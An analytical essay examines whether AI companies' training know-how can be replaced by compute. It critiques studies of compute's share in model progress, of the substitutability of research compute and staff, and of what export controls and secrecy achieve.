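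The figure for GPT-4.5 is also probably much too high. Epoch AI's highest estimates for the training run are 100,000 H100s and 165 days. At full theoretical speed, those chips would perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, or twice that with lower-precision arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, the top of the range that Denain and Wu thought likely, the total is about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's separate list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI inferred that number from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

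The slope is also a weak point because it is 0.47 instead of 0.79 among the 61 largest models from major developers. Extra compute therefore seems to improve the largest models less. The table shows how much of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would be due to compute under different assumptions.

| GPT-4.5's compute | Slope 0.79 (all models) | Slope 0.47 (large models) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the study's figure | 115% | 68% |
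| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from the largest likely cluster | 87% | 51% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's list | 59% | 35% |

The lower right-hand figures are probably too pessimistic, because overstating closed models' compute would itself have flattened the slope for large models. But the 80–90% figure depends on a particular guess about one unpublished number.

Mertens and colleagues knew the estimates were uncertain and repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 was then the best model of the last period, and compute was again the largest contributor to the improvement, at 1.5 in log-odds. Judging by the two scores, the total improvement was 1.8, although the study's table gives 2.5.

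This check overstates the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The study's figure, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the rule of thumb gives for all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so its training took about an eighteenth of that compute. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter. That share is approximate because correcting every mixture of experts in the data would also change the slope. Even so, most of V3's lead over Llama 2 comes from something other than a bigger final run, and V3 is the one frontier model with well-documented compute.

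The researchers also tried other curve shapes and finer time periods, and their results hardly changed. But every test used the same compute figures, so none could reveal a problem with them. Compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier in these years, since it grew at least 80-fold even on Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 80–90%.

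### Microsoft's 60 and DeepSeek's 2.3

Few people in the field would believe the developer effects taken literally, which imply that Microsoft trained models 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek. Microsoft later borrowed DeepSeek's methods for MAI-Thinking-1.

Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek comes partly from the way the study counts mixtures of experts, which makes DeepSeek-V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was. The advantage is also mostly in small models. By the same conversion, Microsoft is about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek among models below the median in compute, but only 1.3 times as efficient among those above it.

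Microsoft's best-known small models of the period, the Phi series, learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models. The equation counts the compute used to train the small model (the student) but not the model that wrote its data (the teacher), so this method, called distillation, looks like superior know-how. DeepSeek-V3 also benefited, since DeepSeek passed on some of R1's reasoning ability to it during post-training, but the effect is likely to be larger for a small model with a much stronger teacher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's compute should include that of a larger model that wrote its training data. In the dispute about know-how, the teacher's compute should be included, because a newcomer without access to the teacher couldn't repeat the result with the student's compute alone.

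A company can also raise its scores by preparing its models for the type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating. A developer who trains a model on many multiple-choice questions has not given it the answers to MMLU-Pro, but the model will do better than an equally capable one without the practice. They found that such training distorts comparisons between models, which include estimates of developer effects.

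Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics when they repeated the analysis with 785 models on the hardest problems in a benchmark called MATH. Compute still accounted for most of the performance at the frontier, though its share fell from 75% to 73% between the first period and the last. The factor for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11, private methods mattered somewhat more, and the gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. If so, much of the measured efficiency reflects a choice about which skills to train, and a company could be efficient in mathematics but only average in other areas.

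### Final runs and the cost of know-how

Press coverage credited compute for the progress the study measured. Robotics and Automation News (2026), for example, reported that it came mainly from massive computing power and not from secret techniques. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, keeps the qualification that private techniques matter considerably more for models away from the frontier. No detailed technical reply to the study seems to have appeared.

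Even if the 80–90% were exact, it would not show whether compute can regenerate know-how. The equation includes the compute used to train each model but not the compute used for experiments, which made up about nine tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer effect could therefore come from thousands of ablations, as the reduction claim holds, or from talented staff, as the skill-barrier view holds, without changing the estimate. Separating the two explanations would require adding each company's experiment compute to the equation, but outsiders have usable estimates for only a few companies.

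The slope for compute probably also includes the effect of some know-how. By the time a company trains a larger model, it has usually run more experiments and hired more people. The period effects remove only the field's average progress, and each developer has a single effect for the whole two and a half years. If a company improves faster than average while its models grow, part of that improvement therefore shows up as an effect of compute. A sudden change in a company's recipe, like the one behind the tenfold gain that Meta later claimed, would also be split between the wrong terms.

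The sample also includes only finished, released models. Expensive failures therefore don't lower the estimated return to compute, whether the training run failed or the model was too disappointing to release, as with Meta's Behemoth. Those cases matter most to a newcomer who wants to know what a large cluster will achieve.

The equation can describe a company that uses compute in place of know-how. Suppose a small developer of average efficiency had trained a model in late 2024 with the compute that the study assigns to GPT-4.5. The equation predicts a score of about 80%, compared with GPT-4.5's 84.6%, and the developer could have closed the gap with roughly two and a half times as much compute. No small developer has trained a model with nearly that much compute, so the prediction assumes that the developer would remain as efficient on a huge cluster.

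The data end in March 2025, and the researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but a less dominant one. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took less compute to train. New post-training methods could replace roughly nine tenths of the pre-training compute at equal performance. In an equation like this one, GPT-5's gains would count as efficiency rather than compute. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

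## Estimates of whether compute can replace researchers

Mertens and colleagues' equation can't show whether a company's experiment compute could replace its staff. Two economics researchers, Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure this directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They were interested in a different debate, about whether AI systems that improve their own software could speed up progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out one of the strongest objections, which is that progress needs compute-heavy experiments, so extra researchers may eventually be no help without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu tested this objection using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and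 staff, which the reduction claim also depends on.

### A formula for compute and staff

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. In this one the elasticity stays constant:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. The output, F, is the effective research effort that goes into better training methods.

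Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and a company starts with one unit of each input, so that F is 1. It then gets ten times the compute and keeps the same staff. With an elasticity of 2:

F = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √1)² ≈ 4.3

With an elasticity of 0.5:

F = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.8

In the second case, more compute shrinks only the first term in the denominator. The staff term stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2. The table also includes an elasticity of 1, where the formula becomes √K × √L.

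| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Compute needed to make up for having a tenth of the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | No amount is enough |

The last column is closest to the situation of a rich newcomer with weak staff. The strong form of the reduction claim requires an elasticity of at least 1, and preferably well above it. However, the formula is only reliable near the combinations of compute and researchers that real companies use. For example, an elasticity of 2, taken literally, implies that a company with four times the compute could do without researchers.

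An elasticity below 1 would not refute the reduction claim if staff are easy to obtain, because a newcomer that multiplies both compute and staff by ten gets ten times the output at any elasticity. It would also limit skilled teams with few chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company with a tenth of the compute produces 18% as much, and no amount of extra staff can make up the difference.

### Two answers from the same data

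Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do. If so, the elasticity is the slope in this equation:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(pay / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They took pay from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. No company had published figures for its research compute over time, so they divided Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three. They chose that ratio because a press report had put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024.

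The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make them strong substitutes. But the baseline counts every FLOP as equally useful, whatever the size of the models a company is trying to improve. A second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments it could run at the size of current frontier models. The estimate then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, output depends entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

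The researchers also calculated wider standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, to allow for guesswork in the data. Even with these, the baseline estimate stays above 1 and the other stays below 1 within two standard errors. The disagreement comes from the choice of input, so more precise data on the same quantities would not settle it.

### Why one adjustment reverses the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Over several years, the price of compute falls to a tenth, pay stays the same, and the compute needed for a frontier model grows 1,000-fold. A company increases its research compute 1,000-fold and its staff tenfold.

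If compute is measured in FLOP, researchers have become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen 100-fold. Since 100 is 10², the elasticity is 2. If compute is measured in frontier-size experiments, the company can run exactly as many as before, because each one needs 1,000 times the compute. Each also costs 100 times as much, so researchers have become 100 times cheaper relative to experiments, while experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. Since 10 is the square root of 100, the elasticity is 0.5.

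The right measure depends on how well small experiments predict results at full size. In Microsoft's tests, the gains from adding experts to a model held up as compute increased, but the data mixture that worked best in small models was outperformed in large ones.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the baseline. If it were correctly specified, adding the size of frontier models to the equation should not have changed the estimate. This argument is weaker than it looks because their figure for research compute is always a third of training compute, which puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. This also assumes that every company had enough compute each year for a third of a frontier-size experiment, so only headcount can vary. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute changed a lot.

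The ratio is doubtful. Wu's later work with Denain implies that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other R&D as on final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

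| Data used | Baseline | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but changing how one price was calculated moved the baseline elasticity of substitution to 0.89. Because that is below 1, compute and researchers went from strong substitutes to weak complements.

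Each observation is one company in one year, and 11 of the 27 come from DeepMind. Over the decade compute became much cheaper and companies used far more of it, but they would have used more anyway, because larger models worked better. With so few observations, it is hard to tell how much of the increase was a response to lower prices.

### What headcount and pay leave out

The formula treats all labour as the same. PitchBook doesn't separate researchers from operations staff, and someone whose YOLO runs usually succeed counts the same as any other employee.

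Pay doesn't correct for this, because the equation uses it as the price of labour and not as a measure of skill. Suppose a company hires better researchers, pays them more, and buys more chips because these researchers can use them well. In the data, labour has become more expensive and the company has shifted towards compute, which looks like substitution even though the skill and the chips were useful together. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using only the variation in pay that followed local wages for skilled workers. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13.

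The equation also removes any lasting difference in productivity between companies. This is standard practice, but the skill-barrier view is largely about such differences. If DeepMind had been twice as well organised as OpenAI throughout the period, the estimate would be the same. Even a reliable elasticity of 2.58 would therefore show only that compute can replace additional typical employees, and a newcomer may lack something else.

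Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) had already proposed random compute budgets. Because such experiments are expensive, the 2026 paper also offers the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

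Doubling compute is probably too small a change for estimating the elasticity. With equal weights, it raises output by a factor of 1.46 at an elasticity of 2 and 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two cases much better.

### What researchers say

No published survey seems to have asked researchers at leading companies how much a cut in compute would slow them down. The nearest evidence is about adding labour instead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. That is 900 times as much labour. The researchers thought progress might be 2 to 20 times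 as fast, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute.

These answers, which range from 2 to 20 times the output, imply an elasticity of roughly 0.5 to 0.93 if labour and compute have equal weights. That whole range is below 1, which makes the two complements. With the same weights, 900 times the labour multiplies output by just under 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 30 at 1, and by 240 at 2. The true elasticity could be higher, because large groups of researchers duplicate each other's work, which would also have lowered the answers. The sample is also very small, with only five people interviewed in March 2024.

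Researchers disagreed widely about how much skill can reduce the need for compute. Their estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs ranged from 5% faster to five times faster. One researcher thought better experimental design would add 10 to 15%, while another put the gain at a factor of 2 to 5. If the higher figures are right, an expert team could get several times as much out of the same chips as an ordinary team.

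*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews. In 15, researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

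Some kinds of research also depend on compute more than others. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI researchers who used more compute were more worried that a lack of it would hold them back. CSET's analysts concluded that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for progress. A single elasticity for the whole field may be an average of very different values.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, asserts that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. This sounds right, but it doesn't favour either estimate. With equal weights, output would fall to 43% at an elasticity of 2 and to 18% at 0.5, and either drop would be dramatic.

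### When compute buys the researchers

All these estimates treat staff and compute as separate purchases. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, which was reasonable for that period but is no longer true. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July announcement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

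Whitfill and Wu include a formula for labour once an AI system can fully replace a human researcher:

L = H + A·K/c

H is the number of human researchers. K is now inference compute, the compute used to run trained models, and c is how much of it one AI researcher needs at first. A is the efficiency of the software. Suppose a leading company has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute to run the equivalent of 9,000 more, for a total of 10,000. A newcomer with the same compute and AI system, but a hundredth as many human researchers, has a total of 9,010, about 10% fewer than the leader.

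In this situation the elasticity matters much less to the reduction claim, because a company with ten times the compute can have nearly ten times as much of both inputs. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as they do today, one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

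But the newcomer's rivals have the best AI systems, and they may not share them. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The newcomer might then have to rely on an older or open-weight model, and running more copies of it may not help enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard economic models imply that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He considers this implausible.

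His own model divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do. Since the tasks depend on one another, the human ones limit the total. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited inference compute can't raise output above this multiple of what the human staff would produce alone:

Maximum = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity between tasks. No one has estimated it for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the economy. With that value, the maximum is about 2.2 when AI can do 26% of the tasks, 5.9 when it can do half and 370 when it can do 90%. With an elasticity of 0.17, the bottom of the range for the borrowed figure, the maximum is 2.3 at half and 16 at 90%. So until AI can do most of the work, a newcomer with few good researchers would remain well behind a company with many, however much compute the newcomer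 had.

The tasks that stay human the longest may not be the ones researchers expected. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, one of the company's 2026 models made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models, even though judgement about what to try next had seemed the hardest part of training know-how to replace with compute. Debugging has been harder to automate than many would have guessed. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Neither test measures how well AI would run a newcomer's whole research programme.

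The gain from AI labour also depends on whether experiments continue to limit progress. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a company that adds AI researchers without adding experiments will soon stop benefiting. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, and think better methods of extrapolation could make small experiments more informative. Ho and Whitfill, who gave compute about two thirds of the weight and labour one third, calculated that even at an elasticity of 1, the return to extra research labour falls about threefold once experiments count as an input. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experiment compute, so his results can't help answer this question.

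Such a limit would not preserve the skill barrier, because a newcomer can also use compute to run experiments. Cheap AI labour would reduce the number of people the newcomer needs to hire, but would not much reduce the number of chips it needs. The newcomer would also have to divide those chips between running AI researchers and running the experiments they propose.

For now, AI seems to raise the output of existing staff more than it replaces them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but consider that figure very likely too high. Claude models improved by 16 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index from February 2025, so a fourfold productivity gain comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that each point would have to add 15% for progress to keep accelerating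 without more human researchers or compute. AI tools are most valuable to companies that already have good researchers to direct them, so they may widen a newcomer's staffing disadvantage before they remove it.

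## What compute limits and secrecy would each achieve

Governments can limit how many chips a rival buys or how large a training run anyone may carry out. Companies can keep their methods secret and try to stop staff from leaving. How well either approach works depends on how much compute people need to discover a better method and how much they need to benefit much from it. These amounts can differ enormously. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips, but its advantage over older designs has kept growing as clusters have grown.

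### The cost of 36 published techniques

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training techniques found in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each technique, Barnett added up the FLOP for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. Barnett also recorded the peak speed of the researchers' hardware, because some techniques need many chips for a short time. The table gives a few examples, with hardware in H100 equivalents.

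| Technique | What it does | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Relates tokens to each other through attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's stored numbers among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

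Eight H100s running at 35% of their peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about four hours. A quarter of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations. Many of these only rearrange a calculation without changing its mathematical result, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model.

Barnett then counted how many techniques researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. They could have developed about half under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically.

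However, the requirements are rising. Excluding techniques that used negligible FLOP, the compute used to develop a new technique grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. At 2.53-fold growth a year, a fixed cap set at 100 times what a typical technique needs would be too low for one within five years. On this trend, the median technique would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But the trend may partly reflect the compute researchers had rather than what they needed, since teams with more hardware also used more operations.

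The biggest weakness of these estimates is that they cover only the experiments in the published papers. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that a technique built on, and most of the later work showing that it still helped in larger models. For SwiGLU, they leave out the comparisons in which Yi Tay and several colleagues showed it was worth using. If every technique actually took ten times the reported compute, a cap would have to be ten times as high to let half of them through.

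The figures are a minimum for the compute researchers used, but they can overstate how much was needed, because researchers with less compute would have run smaller tests and given up on weak ideas sooner. The count also gives a minor technique the same weight as the Transformer, which mattered far more and fits easily under both caps.

### Improvements that need scale to pay off

A compute cap that leaves a discovery possible can still make it much less useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token after another, to the Transformer. The study trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly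 high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger model. Extrapolating to the scale of models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The Chinchilla correction is also scale-dependent. Most of the other changes the researchers tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, whatever the model's size. By 2023, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM was a factor of 3,360. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla a factor of 3.7, which leaves 2.6 for everything else. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress.

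These figures are revised from the study's first version, which put the gain at 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* starts from the 21,400 figure and estimates that a factor of 155 would have remained if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

The first version of the study gives an efficiency gain of only about 20-fold for the same 10¹⁸ FLOP, but 155-fold fits its measurements better. The gain from the Transformer slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute and is about 60-fold at that scale. Multiplying by 1.3 for later changes to the Transformer and by 2 for mixtures of experts gives 156. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from adopting the Transformer, which people could do only once. Without it, efficiency at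 fixed compute rose by a factor of 2.6 in eight years.

That number is very low, and it probably understates progress. It leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which the researchers considered too uncertain to include. The gain of 2 for mixtures of experts comes from earlier literature, and Forethought cites later work that found gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about how large it is. The figures for large models are also extrapolated from much smaller ones. By the rule of thumb, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve to roughly 65,000 times that compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

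Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, with a looser method. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes thinks changes to the learning algorithm have multiplied efficiency by perhaps 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits that 600-fold saving into possible factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the chips and 8 for better data. These numbers were chosen to fit the total, so they show only that such a split is possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

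The commenter who raised the Gopher comparison objected that Byrnes relied on a study of about six changes, although the field has produced more than 40. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models use many that the study never tested, and Muon alone may contribute a factor of 2. One of the study's researchers replied that it covers only the years up to 2023. Byrnes then raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10. The commenter was right that the study is incomplete, but a few more factors of 2 would not turn a yearly gain of 30% into the threefold gain that forecasters usually assume.

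### Does compute make discoveries easier?

Forethought infers that scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a clumsy version at today's scale might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and its developers could hardly miss the difference. If so, researchers with more compute would need less judgement to recognise a good idea, which would support the reduction claim where it is weakest.

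But somebody still has to think of the clumsy version and write the software to train it, and a larger cluster does neither.

Researchers also disagree about whether the important discoveries need large experiments. In the Epoch AI newsletter on how fast algorithms can advance, Henry Josephson argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson replies that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for experiments they consider small.

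For the Transformer, the evidence favours Davidson. All the experiments in the original paper together took half as much compute as Microsoft needs to train the smallest model on its ladder once. The Transformer's advantage was already obvious at that scale. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the basic version needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times as much.

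Josephson's argument is stronger when small tests give misleading results. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering claiming that removing poor text helps models trained with little compute but eventually harms those trained with a lot. Microsoft needed two huge runs to find a similar reversal with its science-heavy data mixture. A company restricted to small runs might filter its data for years without discovering that this hurts larger models, though the filtering would do little harm while its own models stayed small.

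### How long secrecy delays a rival

If experiments can regenerate training know-how, a secret delays a rival by the time it takes to repeat them:

Delay = cost of the experiments / rival's yearly spending on experiments

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. A rival with Z.ai's $216 million a year would take about 21 years to spend as much, while one with $5 billion a year would take about 11 months.

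The estimate of 21 years of secrecy is too long, because the $4.5 billion includes idle chips and product work and because the rival's budget also grows. Z.ai's rose more than fivefold in half a year. The table shows the effect of correcting for both, assuming for illustration that a third of the spending produced know-how and that the rival's budget doubles each year.

| Assumptions | Rival starting at $216 million a year | Rival starting at $5 billion a year |
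|---|---|---|
| All $4.5 billion produced know-how, and the rival's budget is constant | 21 years | 11 months |
| A third of it produced know-how, and the budget is constant | 7 years | 4 months |
| All of it produced know-how, and the budget doubles every year | 4.4 years | 11 months |
| A third of it produced know-how, and the budget doubles every year | 3 years | 4 months |

Cheaper chips would shorten these delays further, and so would any knowledge of which experiments worked, because a rival could skip the failures. OpenAI gave its competitors one such hint by releasing o1. Even three years looks too long, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only 3 to 10 months, depending on the test. However, the open models' developers had help from published research and, in some cases, distillation.

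The formula can underestimate the delay for a rich rival. It gives a rival with $50 billion a year a delay of about one month, but one large training run takes around three. It also counts only one year of OpenAI's experiments and assumes that the rival's staff can choose and interpret their own experiments.

A secret lasts longer against a rival with less compute. If export controls on chips halve the compute a company has for experiments, they double the time it needs to repeat someone else's work. The controls and secrecy therefore strengthen each other, and a company that publishes its methods removes part of the delay that the controls create. Secrecy delays Google or Meta much less, because they have enough compute to repeat most of a competitor's experiments in a year or less.

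Some improvements to training give larger gains at larger scale. A developer with few chips would take longest to rediscover such a method, but would also gain least from stealing it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where better algorithms stop helping once their quality outruns the available training compute. A small developer in that position could steal all of OpenAI's secrets and still be limited by its lack of chips. Secrecy protects more when a method works at any scale, like most of the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But it may protect less than a list of the methods suggests, because methods can give less together than their separate gains imply. Multiplying the separate gains in that study would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

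MIT FutureTech notes that private techniques matter more away from the frontier, so secrecy may be most valuable for small models. But where those models get their efficiency from distillation, a company has to protect its models' outputs as well as its methods.

### When the know-how moves with people

An employee who changes jobs can bring the new employer a result that took a lot of compute to find. At the chip speed and price that Denain and Wu assumed, the two runs that exposed Microsoft's bad data mixture would have cost about $12 million, which Z.ai spends on R&D compute in about three weeks. Before Microsoft published the finding, anyone who had worked on the project could have passed it on in a sentence.

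For results like this, hiring someone who knows them costs less than repeating the experiments, and the claim that know-how reduces to compute still holds. If skill is a barrier separate from compute, staff movement matters more, because a good researcher keeps choosing better experiments after the old results are out of date. Written secrets would then matter less, as they did for the laboratories that copied the TEA laser.

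A company that believes this should worry more about losing people than documents. One person who leaves may still take fairly little know-how with them, as when Yi Tay had to work at Reka without Google's hardware staff. A rival that hires a group who have already worked together is a greater threat, and Microsoft came closer to doing that when it recruited about two dozen people from DeepMind.

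If researchers develop judgement by seeing many experiments succeed and fail, they will develop it more slowly at a company that keeps each team's results secret from the others. I infer this from how people like Tay and Wei describe their own intuition, and I know of no measurement of the effect.

Governments would also have to consider more than chips, because a chip ban does not stop a researcher from going home or a company such as DeepSeek from publishing what it has learned. If the United States made it harder for Chinese AI researchers to come or remain, it could strengthen China's teams while restricting their hardware.

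### Export controls

Barnett argues that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips. DeepSeek's record supports this, since it developed 5 of the 17 techniques that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. However, developers tend to cite their own work, which inflates that share.

I think this conclusion is too strong, because the cap test shows which experiments a developer could run, not how many. A company with a fifth of the chips can still run almost any of the experiments behind those 36 techniques, but only a fifth as many in a year. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, a company that loses four fifths of its research compute and keeps its staff produces 52% as much research at an elasticity of 2, and 33% as much at an elasticity of 0.5. Neither elasticity is well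 established, but either would slow research substantially, by a factor of about two or three, even if no single discovery became impossible.

The controls also limit how much a developer gains from its discoveries. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that hardware restrictions can slow progress but not stop it. In its experiments on small models, changes that should help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. But DeepSeek-V3's most important methods, such as its mixture of experts, work best with a lot of compute, according to both the paper and Epoch AI's newsletter. A rival under export controls may therefore be unable to get the full benefit of its good ideas.

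The study is less convincing about which changes depend on scale. One of its examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory when a finished model generates text. A test of training loss would probably not show that benefit at any scale.

If anyone with enough compute can rebuild the know-how, export controls should limit both a rival's final training run and its ability to rebuild that know-how, since both need compute. If skill is a separate barrier, a good team keeps its skill under export controls, which may even push it to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek's memory-saving attention suggests.

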